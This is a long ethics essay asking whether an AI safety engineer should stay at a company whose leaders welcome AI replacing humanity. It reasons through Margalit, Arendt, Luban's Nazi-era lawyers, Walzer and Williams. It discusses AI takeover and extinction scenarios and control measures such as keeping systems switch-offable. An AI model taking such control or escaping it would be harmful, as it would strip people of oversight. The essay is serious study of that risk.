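In 1944 Rudolf Kastner negotiated on behalf of the Jews of Hungary with Adolf Eichmann, who was in charge of deporting Jews to the camps. According to *Judging Evil in the Trial of Kastner*, the plan was to exchange ten thousand trucks for nearly a million lives. It failed, and the Nazis sent about 400,000 Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz, though Kastner saved a group of people. On Margalit's criteria, bargaining of this kind was a bad deal, perhaps a terrible one, but not the rotten kind that he tells people to refuse no matter what. The plan seems rotten on a literal reading of the definition, because trucks for the German army would have helped to keep the regime going. But Eichmann was holding the victims hostage, and the aim was to prevent something much worse than the help the trucks would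 have given.

### Whether painless replacement would be rotten

Margalit's definition of a rotten compromise depends on cruelty and humiliation, and the advocates of succession do not propose to be cruel. Suppose AI systems took over and every human died one night, asleep and without fear. Nobody would suffer, so there would be no cruelty as Margalit defines it. There would be some humiliation, because somebody would have decided humanity's fate without consulting it, as people do with wildlife. Margalit calls agreements that treat humans as nonhumans without cruelty "indecent" and reserves "rotten" for those that add cruelty. A deal to replace humanity painlessly would therefore be indecent, and one would have to judge it on its merits, as with shabby deals.

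An agreement to kill everybody in their sleep is worse than many agreements that prop up a brutal government. Margalit's definition of the agreements nobody may make wrongly excludes it because he wrote the definition for regimes, which need living subjects to be cruel to. He singles out inhuman regimes because they attack the basis of morality, which concerns how human beings should treat one another simply as human beings. Ending the human species would leave no such relations to protect. So by his reasons, though not by his definition, nobody may agree to a painless replacement.

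Sutton and others who favour succession would also reject the reasons. If they are right that digital minds could matter as much as human ones, Margalit cannot simply assume, as he does, that morality rests on membership of the human species.

Another part of his account, the "desert generation" test, does not depend on the premise. He named it after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. A generation may choose to sacrifice itself for its children, he told his 2009 audience, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on it. He uses the test to limit how long a compromise may leave people under an inhuman regime, but it applies more strongly to replacement, because the living would make the whole sacrifice and the beneficiaries would not even be their children. Someone who believes, as Michael Druggan did, that the successors would matter enormously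 can still think that nobody has the right to sacrifice eight billion people for them. Sutton's own condition that change should be voluntary supports the same conclusion.

In the milder form of replacement, people stay alive and comfortable but decide nothing. The label "indecent" fits this well. In Musk's comparison with chimpanzees in protected zones, more capable beings treat humans kindly, but as nonhumans. Such a future need not be cruel, and much about it could be negotiated, such as which decisions people would keep and whether they could take others back.

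Bargaining with a chief executive who hopes AI will succeed humanity is still not like bargaining with Hitler. According to a review in Commonweal, Margalit distinguishes Hitler, who shut some people out of moral concern altogether, from Stalin, whose regime was cruel but did not reject the idea of shared humanity in the same way. Margalit thinks compromise with Stalin was more acceptable for that reason. The chief executive denies that being human gives anyone priority, but he shuts no human being out of moral concern. His view is alarming in someone who is building powerful AI, but talking to him about test schedules is not rotten in itself.

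### Whether the engineer has a deal at all

All of this assumes that an employee can be a party to a compromise over replacement, but the safety engineer seems to lack most of what that requires.

She has little to trade. Her one real concession is to stay, and she can threaten to leave, but the company can hire other testers. The chief executive does not need her consent for a release. If he accepts her advice when it suits him and ignores it otherwise, she concedes a lot and he concedes almost nothing. Lepora, in her own work, holds that someone who concedes everything has capitulated, though Spang, in *Concessions in Compromise*, disputes this. Either way, one-sided concessions fail Margalit's requirement that both sides give something up.

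Nothing binds the leaders either. Her contract obliges her to test models and the company to pay her, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on the results. When her team gets a release delayed, the chief executive has chosen to delay it, and he can choose differently next time. She may think they have an understanding, but he may not know of it.

The engineer also has no mandate. *Political compromise and dirty hands* points out that representatives who negotiate compromises owe faithful advocacy to the people they represent. No one elected the engineer or asked her to speak for humanity, so she can't accept a slower replacement on its behalf in exchange for dropping her opposition. Margalit observes that most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party. The Czechoslovaks travelled to Munich in 1938, but the powers did not let them present their case. Most people alive today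 do not know about the engineer's conversations with her chief executive.

An insider can bargain away only what is hers, such as her time, her signature and her good name. Her silence may not qualify, because if she agrees not to tell the public about a dangerous test result in return for a four-week delay, she is trading away information that other people need to protect themselves.

So in most weeks she is an employee who contributes to a project and tries to improve it, not a party to a compromise over replacement, and the account of complicity describes her better. She does compromise when she makes specific bargains, such as the one over outside reviewers. These bargains deserve closer attention than a vague belief that she has come to terms with the company, because she can write them down and check whether the other side kept its word.

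### The argument that moderating is pointless

Someone may accept all this and still think that the engineer is wasting her time. If the people in charge are content to see humans replaced, then she can only make replacement later or more polite. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The leaders are willing to see humans replaced.
2. An employee can change only those things that her leaders do not much care about.
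3. The leaders care about reaching their goal, so she can change only the manner and date of replacement.
4. Changing the manner and date does not make replacement much less bad.
5. So moderating does little good, while her work still helps the project along.

The third step depends on what kind of willingness the first one describes. A leader who wants succession for its own sake will resist any change that prevents it. But a leader who accepts replacement in exchange for abundance does not want replacement itself. If the engineer can show him a safer way to the same abundance, he has no principled reason to refuse, though it may be slower or more expensive. Musk's statements mostly put him in this second group. The second step is also too strong. Leaders give way on things they care deeply about when customers, courts or much of their staff push hard enough.

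The fourth step fails most clearly when the bargaining is over the date of replacement, at least if replacement means extinction. If everyone is going to die on some date, postponing it by a year gives about eight billion people another year of life, the equivalent of 100 million lifetimes of 80 years. A four-week postponement would give them the equivalent of nearly eight million lifetimes. Helmuth James von Moltke, a lawyer in the German high command, thought a ten-day delay of forced labour worth fighting for.

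These figures apply only to a delay in human replacement, but the engineer delays particular products. If the company makes up the four weeks before its next model, or a rival fills the gap, she has not delayed replacement. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that her four-week delay postpones replacement by four weeks. The expected gain is still about 77,000 lifetimes, which is a lot for one person's work. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the gain falls to less than a tenth of a lifetime, and a few weeks of the company's extra sales may do more harm than that. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the strength of the argument from delay depends on how likely a late release is to postpone replacement.

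Delay also affects whether replacement happens at all, so the argument is wrong to treat the date as a separate matter. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that something will stop the project for good, such as a new chief executive, a law or a staff revolt, the chance that it is stopped within three years is 27 per cent (one minus 0.9 cubed). Three years of delay would therefore cut the probability of replacement by more than a quarter, even if the engineer never changed her leaders' minds. The 10 per cent is invented, and time can also make things worse: a cautious chief executive may give way to a reckless one, or a company may become too powerful for any government to stop. But anyone who thinks the current leaders are unusually willing to risk replacement should expect the next ones, on average, to be less willing.

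Leaders eventually leave. An employee who resigned from Google in 2015 because Larry Page welcomed AI succeeding humans would probably have been right about his views, but Page was in charge for only four more years.

Waiting for better leaders only helps if they can undo what the present ones have done. An insider who cannot change a project's direction may be able to keep it reversible, for example by insisting that people can switch a system off, or that the company does not give an AI control of its own computers until someone has tested how to take that control back. Leaders may agree to such measures without much thought because they look technical and take little effort. They are also the measures most worth winning from a leader who welcomes human replacement, since no successor can reverse extinction.

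The argument that moderating is pointless is strongest when it concerns the manner of replacement. If the engineer only ever makes the transition gentler, she may be making it easier to accept. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American political theorists, raise a similar worry about compromise in general. According to Starr's review *Cockroaches and Compromise*, they criticize Margalit's one-generation limit as arbitrary and say that a deal deserves support if it eases inhumane conditions or makes a bad regime less likely to survive, unless it would block a better improvement later. A softer replacement that the public will tolerate could block the better outcome of no replacement. The engineer should therefore value changes that postpone replacement or keep it reversible above changes that only make it more comfortable. If she can win only the comfortable kind, she should accept that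 moderating is pointless.

### Hiding one's aim

Some leaders would dismiss an employee whose purpose was to hold them back, so she might want to hide that purpose. Hubinger's public warning from inside Anthropic suggests that employees at some companies don't need to, but if Devin Kim's allegations against xAI are true, employees at others may.

Employees do not generally owe their employers an account of their motives. A tester who does her job honestly because she fears the product is no less honest than one who does it for the money. The safety engineer's position is even stronger, because her company's published mission does not mention replacing humanity. She wants the company to do what it tells the public it is doing, and if anyone is hiding a purpose, the chief executive is hiding one as much as she is.

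A promise the engineer doesn't mean to keep is different. Margalit cites Kant's rule that a peace treaty is not valid if one side secretly reserves grounds for a future war, because it is then only a truce. The engineer can treat her work as a truce that leaves her opposition intact, as long as she hasn't told the other side that it is a peace. If she gets her outside reviewers by promising to support the release afterward while secretly planning to leak against it, she has obtained the compromise by fraud. The other side will then distrust the next engineer who offers such a bargain in good faith.

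She might reply that promises made under threat do not count. Margalit considers a threat coercive if every option it leaves a person is noticeably worse than those she had before. The chief executive is threatening to fire her, but she already has another job offer, so the threat is hardly coercive. An immigrant colleague whose visa depends on his job has a stronger claim to have been coerced, but that would not excuse lying to the people who rely on his tests.

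The difficult case is when the chief executive asks the engineer directly whether she would stop the project if she could, and she knows she will lose her job if she says yes. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Few people agree with him, but the engineer has a weaker justification for lying, even if she thinks the company may kill everybody. The lie to the murderer will probably save someone that night, while hers would protect her own chance of doing some good over several years, and she would have to keep lying for as long as she stayed. Meanwhile, allies inside the company would not know to support her, and outsiders could not check whether she was moderating anything. She can decline to answer, or say that she wants the company to release nothing that she believes could end human control, which is true and consistent with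 its stated mission. Being dismissed for that answer would suggest that she had little influence there.

Whatever she hides about her motives, she can't falsify her results, even to stop a release that frightens her. Her reports are useful only because her colleagues, the outside reviewers and perhaps one day a regulator can believe them. A single invented fault would give the chief executive a good reason to ignore all the real ones.

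## The lesser-evil argument, tested on two officials of the Third Reich

The safety engineer has a simpler defence than the claim that she has made a compromise. She can say that the company will build its models whatever she does, that they will be less dangerous if she is there, and that by leaving she would only keep her own hands clean. This is a lesser-evil argument, which justifies taking part in a wrong on the ground that refusing would leave a worse one. For someone deciding whether to stay, it runs as follows:

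1. The project will go ahead whether or not I take part.
2. If I stay, I can make the result less bad than it would be without me.
3. The harm I prevent by staying is greater than any harm I add.
4. When every choice leaves some evil in place, a person ought to choose the least.
5. So I ought to stay, and it would be irresponsible to leave.

Only the fourth premise is a moral principle. The first three are claims of fact, and an employee who likes her job has an obvious motive for believing them.

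### Obedience as support

Many German officials defended themselves after 1945 by saying that they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse, and that people who withdrew into private life had cared only about saving their own souls. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, answered them in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (reprinted in 2023), a lecture she gave in Boston in 1964, according to The Harvard Crimson.

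Arendt conceded that the defence might have made sense if insiders had tried to overthrow Hitler in the early years, since she thought that only a coup or defeat in war could bring down a totalitarian government. But most of the people who offered it were career civil servants rather than conspirators, and she thought that neither Hitler's government nor the later democratic one could have survived without their expertise.

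Arendt objects to the third premise that an official who does his job supports the people he works for, whatever he thinks of them in private. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, she wrote that "in politics obedience and support are the same". Luban finds two arguments behind this. The first is that the regime would have collapsed if all the Germans who later called themselves opponents had stayed at home when the Nazis took over the country's institutions. The second is that by going to work as usual, each of them reassured the others that nothing outrageous was happening. Luban compares them to people who see something alarming, check whether anyone else looks alarmed, and carry on because nobody does. Eichmann said that seeing nobody who opposed the murder of the Jews soothed his conscience most.

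Arendt also said that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil," and she believed that totalitarian governments exploited this. The Nazis introduced anti-Jewish measures gradually, and people accepted each one because they thought refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. An official who compares each measure only with the next worse one can end up approving, step by step, something he would have refused at the beginning.

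She also did not accept that an official was a mere cog because someone else would have done his work. She pointed out that a court will ask him why he became a cog, or why he remained one. Luban turns her argument into rules of thumb. Nobody is asking officials to be martyrs, so they should just go home. Inward opposition doesn't count. They shouldn't justify themselves by saying that the next person would be worse, and they shouldn't expect their judgment to survive the job unchanged.

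Some religious teaching goes further and rejects the fourth premise. Arendt had heard that, according to the Talmud, a community must not surrender one man even for the security of all the others. Her own objections don't depend on so absolute a rule. Someone who thinks it right to choose the lesser evil can still ask whether staying is the lesser evil, and for how long.

### Bernhard Lösener at the Jewish desk

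Luban began his study inclined to agree with Arendt. He treats her warnings as claims of fact and tests them on two lawyers who stayed. If an official could do real good even under Hitler, he reasons, then she must be wrong about officials in less evil governments. He insists that he is not equating any present government with the Third Reich, and applying his cases to AI does not require equating an AI company with it either. The cases are useful because the lawyers' choice between staying and leaving resembles the one facing people inside a dangerous AI project.

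Luban looks above all at how much freedom each man had to protest and resist. He calls this *Spielraum*, a word German engineers use for the variation that a precise machine allows in its parts. An insider's *Spielraum* is the freedom and the allies she has to alter decisions. Luban chose his two lawyers because both could plausibly claim to have reduced the harm, and he says that neither is typical. Their cases can show that mitigation from inside was possible, but not how often the people who tried it succeeded.

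Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In September 1935 his superior ordered him to fly to Nuremberg, where Hitler wanted to announce race laws at the party rally. By Lösener's account, a small team wrote four drafts in two chaotic days, and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians doubt parts of this story because the ministry had prepared much in advance and nobody has found the four drafts.

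The main fight was over who counted as a Jew. A 1933 Nazi law had expelled people with one Jewish grandparent from the civil service, and party radicals now wanted to include anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener won a definition that required three Jewish grandparents, though it also covered half-Jews who practised the religion. He estimated that exempting the other half-Jews protected 100,000 people. He also said he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation to the death camps, which he thought saved 20,000 lives.

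Between these battles he helped to write the laws, the decrees that put them into effect and an official commentary on them. After the mass murders began, he drafted a proposal to sterilize all half-Jews, which his superior Wilhelm Stuckart signed. He later said that the proposal was a decoy, that he and Stuckart had satisfied themselves that sterilization on such a scale was technically impossible, and that they hoped the offer would keep the half-Jews alive.

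Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned of a massacre of deported German Jews near Riga and asked for a transfer. He kept doing his old job for fifteen months before starting the new one. In 1944 he sheltered a man on the run after the bomb plot against Hitler, along with the man's wife, and the Gestapo imprisoned him.

Luban believes that Lösener probably saved many people, but he gives five reasons to distrust the total. Lösener counted entries in race registries and census returns, and protected status on paper did not keep everyone alive. An estimated 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many by hiding, and Lösener's figure for mixed marriages alone is just as high. Himmler may also have had his own reasons for the exemption.

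Lösener could not have known that his gains would last. If Germany had won the war, the regime would almost certainly have turned on the half-Jews as well. He assumed that a party fanatic would have replaced him, although Stuckart was partly on his side and had no evident wish to appoint one. He described his legal battles but not the rest of his ten years in the job, which can hardly have been harmless. By staying in office, he may also have made a criminal government look normal to other people.

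The lack of any account of ordinary working days is the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to follow Lösener's example, because a person who stays to moderate tends to remember the days on which she moderated something. His 1950 memoir is also a self-defence. It omits that he had joined an antisemitic Masonic lodge in 1920 and boasted in 1931 of recruiting for the Nazi Party with a speech on the "Jewish question".

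One of Lösener's victories shows how little a concession on paper can achieve. He had fought for a paragraph that would have cancelled the rules by which private clubs excluded Jews. Within weeks of his winning it, Hitler verbally ordered that it not be enforced. Lösener helped conceal the order. His official commentary did not hint at it, and when other ministries asked what the rules now meant, he sent them deliberately obscure replies.

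### Helmuth James von Moltke and the outvoted minority

Helmuth James von Moltke, who came from a famous military family, never joined the Nazi Party. In the 1930s he was a lawyer in Berlin, at a firm that helped Jews and others to emigrate. In 1939 he joined the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, as an adviser on international law. His job was to get the armed forces to comply with that law, so he could oppose atrocities as part of his official duties.

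In November 1939, 25 officials opposed Moltke on a measure of economic warfare and he lost. The next morning he got his chief's backing and resumed the fight, and two days later he had won, though he compared it to beheading a hydra. In March 1940 he lost again in a large meeting, this time on a question that his biographers think concerned the shooting of French prisoners. Even Bürkner, his sympathetic superior, deserted him. Moltke then used the right of every official to put a dissent on record, which took the matter to an admiral. The admiral was persuaded in five minutes, and the next day Hitler issued an order that adopted Moltke's conclusion.

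He also prevented a plan for the Gestapo to assassinate the British ambassador to Switzerland, and another to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. He failed on other occasions. When he wrote that taking revenge on prisoners of war was illegal, General Keitel, head of the high command, dismissed the memorandum.

At a meeting in November 1941, Moltke alone opposed 24 men over a decree to make Jews outside Germany stateless, including those the Nazis had deported. The decree came from Lösener's ministry. Moltke halted it temporarily, but it was issued on 25 November, less than three weeks after the meeting. A year later Hitler issued the Commando Order, which required the army to shoot captured commandos even if they were in uniform. Moltke told Bürkner that no order of Hitler's could repeal certain imperatives. Bürkner, who had been unwilling, signed what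 Moltke put in front of him, but the order remained in force.

Luban rightly counts Bürkner's change of mind as a sign of Moltke's influence, but it saved no commandos. An insider who reports that her boss now agrees with her may likewise have changed his mind without changing the outcome. Moltke himself warned a colleague that anyone who wanted to see his own proposals carried out had better not work in their office.

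The evidence for Moltke is better than for Lösener, because most of it comes from letters he wrote to his wife within a day or two of the events, when he was not trying to persuade a court. The letters are still his own account of his influence, but they record his failures as plainly as his successes.

Moltke had exceptional freedom to act. His name and title protected him, the Abwehr kept its personnel files out of the Gestapo's hands, and its chief secretly opposed Hitler. Moltke could also travel abroad and read accurate reports of the war. Luban thinks he created some of his freedom himself. Most of the officials in those meetings were not resisters, and the ones who agreed with him kept quiet. Moltke noticed that someone always had to take a stand first, but that a surprising number of others then did the same.

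Luban connects this with experiments by the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who found that a consistent minority can shift the opinion of a small group. He admits that the meetings went differently, because Moltke appealed to a superior instead of converting the 25. Moltke's courage would have achieved much less without the right to register a dissent and a superior willing to read it. Lösener had allies throughout his ministry, but his opponents in the party and the SS were more powerful than any of these allies and despised lawyers.

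The Gestapo discovered the Kreisau Circle, a secret group Moltke had assembled to plan Germany's reconstruction after Hitler, and the regime executed him for it in January 1945.

### Reasons to quit and conditions for staying

Luban can think of four reasons why an official in either man's position should have resigned, and he argues that none of them applied. An official who can do no good by staying merely takes part in evil, but both men saved lives. A resignation in protest might inspire others, but Luban finds no historical evidence that either man's would have. Staying might corrupt the official's judgment, as Arendt warned, but Luban thinks both men kept their principles. Staying might also contribute to the moral breakdown of colleagues. Luban suspects this mattered most to Arendt, but he thinks the concrete good these two men did far outweighed it.

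He is least convincing about judgment. In October 1941 Moltke told his wife that he had a "terrible feeling" of having let himself be corrupted, because atrocities tormented him without provoking any spontaneous reaction. He kept resisting, so he can't have lost much of his judgment. Lösener's case is harder. In 1935 he was arguing over how many Jewish grandparents made someone a Jew under the law, and a few years later he was drafting a proposal for mass sterilization and defending it as better than death. The proposal may have been a decoy, as he claimed. But Arendt described this pattern, in which an official moves from one horror to a greater one and justifies each by pointing to something worse, and Lösener's own assurance that his conscience was intact can't settle the matter.

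On the first premise, Luban grants Arendt that the regime would have fallen if everyone had gone home. "The trouble is that very few will go home," he writes, and so a single official has to decide what to do while most of the others stay. He is right about the single official, but each official could truthfully say that the work would go on without him only because so many colleagues were saying the same thing. A group that can agree to leave together is therefore in a different position from a person who leaves alone, and someone who relies on the first premise should at least have asked her colleagues what they would do.

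Luban concludes that staying can be right, but only if the official continually tries to accomplish some good or prevent some concrete evil, and that anyone who stays and becomes complacent has no excuse. Loyalty to colleagues and a sense of professional duty make it hard to keep trying, as does the wish to save one's influence for a more important fight, which James C. Thomson called the effectiveness trap.

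Active resistance may also help an official keep her commitments. To object aloud, she has to work out her reasons, and once she has objected in front of others, she will find it embarrassing to back down. Luban suspects this is how both of his lawyers kept their commitments. He offers this as a plausible guess, and two cases can hardly support a stronger claim.

The remaining condition is enough room for manoeuvre, which an official can't secure by effort alone. She needs allies, or at least colleagues who silently sympathize and will not obstruct her. Without them, Luban says, she is taking part in an evil that she cannot mitigate, so Arendt is right about her and she should leave.

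### Cover for the regime

Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson (2021) accept Luban's question of whether a lawyer can do any good by staying, but argue in *Response* that he examined each man's allies, opponents and victories at work and paid too little attention to what law did for the regime. Authoritarian governments need more than force, and courts, statutes and legal departments make them look rational and restrained to citizens, officials and foreign investors.

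On this view Lösener's main success looks worse. Bilsky and Davidson suggest that by narrowing the definition of a Jew, he may have made the persecution more acceptable to the German public and prevented a revolt against a broader law, which would have affected many more families. They pose this as a question and offer no evidence that a revolt was likely, but Luban's own article gives some support for their suggestion. Lösener argued at Nuremberg that a broad definition might turn every German family with a Jewish relative against the regime. He chose that argument because appeals to humanity would not have persuaded Hitler. If the argument was true, he was offering the Nazis a way to persecute most German Jews with less opposition.

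Moltke may have unintentionally done something similar. A legal department staffed by reputable lawyers, whose job was to check that the army obeyed international law, could have helped Germans believe that the army was not systematically committing atrocities. Bilsky and Davidson also suggest that Swiss banks might have lent less to a government that did not pretend to act legally. Foreign lawyers, too, can help keep up such appearances. Kroncke (2025), in *Legal Complicity in an Age of Resurgent Authoritarianism*, traces how American lawyers justified their work with states such as China by the belief that economic development would bring democracy.

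Their other two examples both come from Nazi Germany and support opposite conclusions. Georg Konrad Morgen was an SS judge who investigated corruption among concentration camp staff. He considered himself devoted to justice, yet he accepted the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners at Buchenwald as legal. When he discovered the gas chambers, he thought of telling the foreign press but persuaded himself that he could do more by staying and prosecuting the officers who ran them for corruption. He supposed that he could use his power over individual officers to stop the killing, but the plan failed.

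Bilsky and Davidson trace Morgen's mistake to what Ernst Fraenkel, a German-Jewish lawyer, called the dual state. Ordinary courts and laws still operated in Nazi Germany, but alongside them was a sphere of arbitrary power, and the people who controlled it could intervene in any case they cared about. Morgen won his cases only as long as they allowed it.

Fraenkel had learned this from his own practice. He worked outside the government, defending people the regime prosecuted, and tried to keep their cases in the ordinary courts. After a few victories he realized that an acquittal could be dangerous, because the Gestapo might seize the client afterwards. So he sometimes preferred to lose, and he advised clients to admit to things they had not done so that they would go to prison instead of a concentration camp. He also wrote secretly about how the system worked, and published *The Dual State*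 abroad in 1941. He protected individuals, as Lösener claimed to have done, but without drafting anything for the regime.

Luban says that Lösener could have done nothing if he had left. Fraenkel's example suggests that this was not true of every lawyer, though no private lawyer had Lösener's access to Stuckart and Himmler. Bilsky and Davidson don't claim that officials should always leave, and they admit that a structural view makes the choice harder. An official can't measure in advance much of what they want her to weigh, such as public opinion or the confidence of foreign bankers. Luban knew how the war ended when he judged his two lawyers, which Lösener could not know when he had to decide in 1935.

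Erica Newland, who also replied to Luban, had faced a milder version of the choice as a lawyer in the US Justice Department from 2016 to 2018, a period that included the first two years of the Trump administration. In *Response*, Newland (2021) stresses that this administration was not at all equivalent to the Nazi regime, but she recognized the dilemma. Luban quotes an earlier remark in which she compared staying on to arguing for exceptions to the Nuremberg Laws and then using those exceptions to excuse having served the regime at all.

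Newland would add two questions to his framework, whether the official left much of her own room for manoeuvre unused and whether, by staying, she created room for manoeuvre for the regime. The second question is more probing, because a skilled official can create that room through her best work. A lawyer who finds a narrow, defensible version of an unlawful policy has softened it, but she has also given her superiors a policy they can carry out.

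Friedrich Reck, a conservative aristocrat in Munich who loathed Hitler, had made a cruder form of this accusation in his secret diary in 1944. The day after the bomb plot failed, he wrote that the men behind it had turned Germany over to a criminal, had provided cover for his crimes for years, and were now betraying him to give themselves an alibi. He included Moltke by name. Reck was in danger himself when he wrote this, and he later died in Dachau. Arendt quoted the passage and agreed with it.

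Luban replies that the charge is unjust to Moltke, who had opposed the Nazis from the start, had no part in the bomb plot and was already in prison when it took place. Reck almost certainly knew nothing about Moltke's legal work. But Luban recognizes that Reck's mistake also makes the diary disturbing. If a man who followed the news closely and hated the Nazis could take Moltke for a supporter, less hostile Germans could easily do the same and feel reassured. Although Reck misjudged Moltke's intentions, he may have been right about how Moltke appeared to the public, which had only appearances to judge by.

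### What carries over to an AI company

Lösener and Moltke faced crimes that were already happening to particular people, and an official who got one person off a list had done some good even if he failed with all the rest. The safety engineer faces a danger that may never materialize. She will never know whom she has saved, and if the company's models turn out to be harmless, she may have saved nobody. This makes Luban's demand for concrete results hard to apply to her. The nearest equivalent is a decision she can show she changed, such as a release the company cancelled or a test it would otherwise have skipped.

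Moltke's method applies better than Lösener's to an AI project that could cause human extinction. Lösener narrowed the group of people a persecution would reach, but if AI kills everyone, a model that is safer in some respects has spared no one. The engineer's task is closer to Moltke's attempts to block particular orders, at least when an order concerns a system that people could not later bring back under control. In a milder future where humans survive but have little say, she might fight for exceptions as Lösener did, and would run the risk that Bilsky and Davidson see in his approach.

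Uncertainty also makes her participation less bad than theirs, because her company might cause a catastrophe, whereas their government was murdering people. In Jotwell, a journal of short legal reviews, a reviewer of Luban's article suggests that the degree of evil should affect the answer, and that Arendt may have been so strict because her example was so extreme. But the reviewer also warns that people find it easier to make excuses when the stakes look lower. An employee who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can excuse every release on the grounds that this one will probably do no harm.

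The clearest difference is in the danger of resisting. Moltke lost his life and Lösener nearly lost his, while the engineer risks only her job and has another lined up. Because she needs less courage to object, she has less excuse for not objecting. Newland's question about unused room for manoeuvre is therefore harsher for her than for an official who had to fear the Gestapo.

The two cases differ less clearly in the freedom to resign. Luban notes that Lösener could have left the Interior Ministry without persecution, though he would have been out of work. He could not, however, have explained his reasons in a newspaper the next day. An AI employee who leaves can usually say a good deal about why, and can keep working on the same problem for a university, a regulator or a research institute. When Arendt told officials to go home, she was thinking of a society in which every public job, even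 sports journalism, required people to accept the regime's principles. The engineer can leave this employer without withdrawing from public life, so the engineer's conclusion that leaving would be irresponsible needs more support than Lösener's did.

The engineer can also answer Reck's charge in a way that Moltke could not. Moltke had to hide his opposition from almost everyone, which is why a fellow opponent mistook him for an accomplice. If she says publicly that she thinks the company's course is dangerous, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic, the people who hear her will not take her presence as an endorsement. They may still find her presence reassuring, because they assume a company that employs such critics can't be too reckless.

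Luban expects insiders to have more freedom to act in ordinary organizations than under Hitler, but one of his own footnotes contains a counterexample. A lawyer in the Reagan administration objected that it would be illegal to let religious universities keep their tax exemptions while discriminating by race, and her superiors fired her immediately. Moltke could insist on a written dissent in the middle of a world war and keep working in the same office. The safety engineer should find out which situation is closer to hers. If she cannot take an objection to a release above the manager who wants it, she lacks the procedure that made several of Moltke's victories possible.

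Even a good procedure may work only when the chief executive lets it. An AI company can be a small dual state, where written rules for testing and release apply on ordinary days, but the leader can set them aside when a rival is about to launch. An engineer who has won a dozen minor cases under the rules may conclude, as Morgen did, that she can use them to stop the most serious harms. The only good evidence for this is a case in which the rules prevented something the leader badly wanted. Until she has seen one, she should assume she won her cases because the leader allowed it.

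## Dirty hands: whether a justified choice to stay still leaves a wrong

Suppose the safety engineer has found the evidence she was looking for. Under the company's rules, her tests once stopped a release that the chief executive badly wanted, so she can fairly believe that the project is less dangerous with her in it. Under the lesser-evil argument, she should stay. Many people would add that she has nothing to feel guilty about, since she has made the best choice open to her.

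In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) argued that an act of government can be exactly the right thing to do, judged by its results, and still leave the person who does it "guilty of a moral wrong". He took the term "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Philosophers call what remains afterwards, such as guilt, regret or a debt to somebody, the moral remainder.

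### The politician who orders torture

Walzer imagines a politician who wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and independence for the colony. He means it, though he has noticed that the promise wins votes, and he bears no blame for the war, which he always opposed. He goes straight to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. He must first decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off within 24 hours in apartment buildings around the city. He believes torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order because people may otherwise die in the explosions.

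On Walzer's account, the politician who orders torture does what he has to do and also commits a moral crime. He should feel more than the sadness of St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who killed in a just war, because Augustine did not think such killing was wrong. The politician does think torture is wrong, so he should believe that he is guilty and perhaps do penance. Someone who was only moral would have refused and kept his hands clean, and someone who was only a politician "would pretend that they were clean". The politician's willingness to bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man.

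In a more ordinary example, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. His supporters should hope that he makes the deal and that he hates making it. He hesitates partly because he can't tell whether he is tempted for the sake of the campaign or his own career.

### George and Jim

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a book written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, the British philosopher Bernard Williams offered two cases in which he thought this reasoning missed something.

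George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably push the research along with more zeal. He is offering George the job partly because this man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

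Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in the square of a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a foreign guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners and other villagers are begging him to accept.

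A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find neither case difficult. Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but that in both cases the utilitarian leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If Jim refuses, Pedro is still the one who does the killing. A captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. A chief executive who told the engineer that resigning would make the next dangerous release her doing would be making much the same false claim.

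Williams uses "integrity" to mean that people's actions are their own because they come from the commitments they build their lives around, such as a person, a cause or a hatred of cruelty. The utilitarian asks George to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and to drop it because a zealous stranger's plans have changed which choice gives the best total. That cuts George off from his own convictions. Accusing him of squeamishness, or of wanting to keep his hands clean, doesn't help, because that charge depends on treating his reluctance as only an unpleasant feeling, whereas to him it expresses a judgment that the work is wrong.

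The AI employee's position is closer to George's than to Jim's. Jim must act once and knows what each choice will bring. George would go to the laboratory every day for years, based on a guess about how another man would have done the job. The people the weapons might kill have never heard of him. Williams suggests that it may matter whether those at risk are actual and present, or hypothetical, future or merely elsewhere. The people the AI employee hopes to protect are also elsewhere, and the danger to them is in the future.

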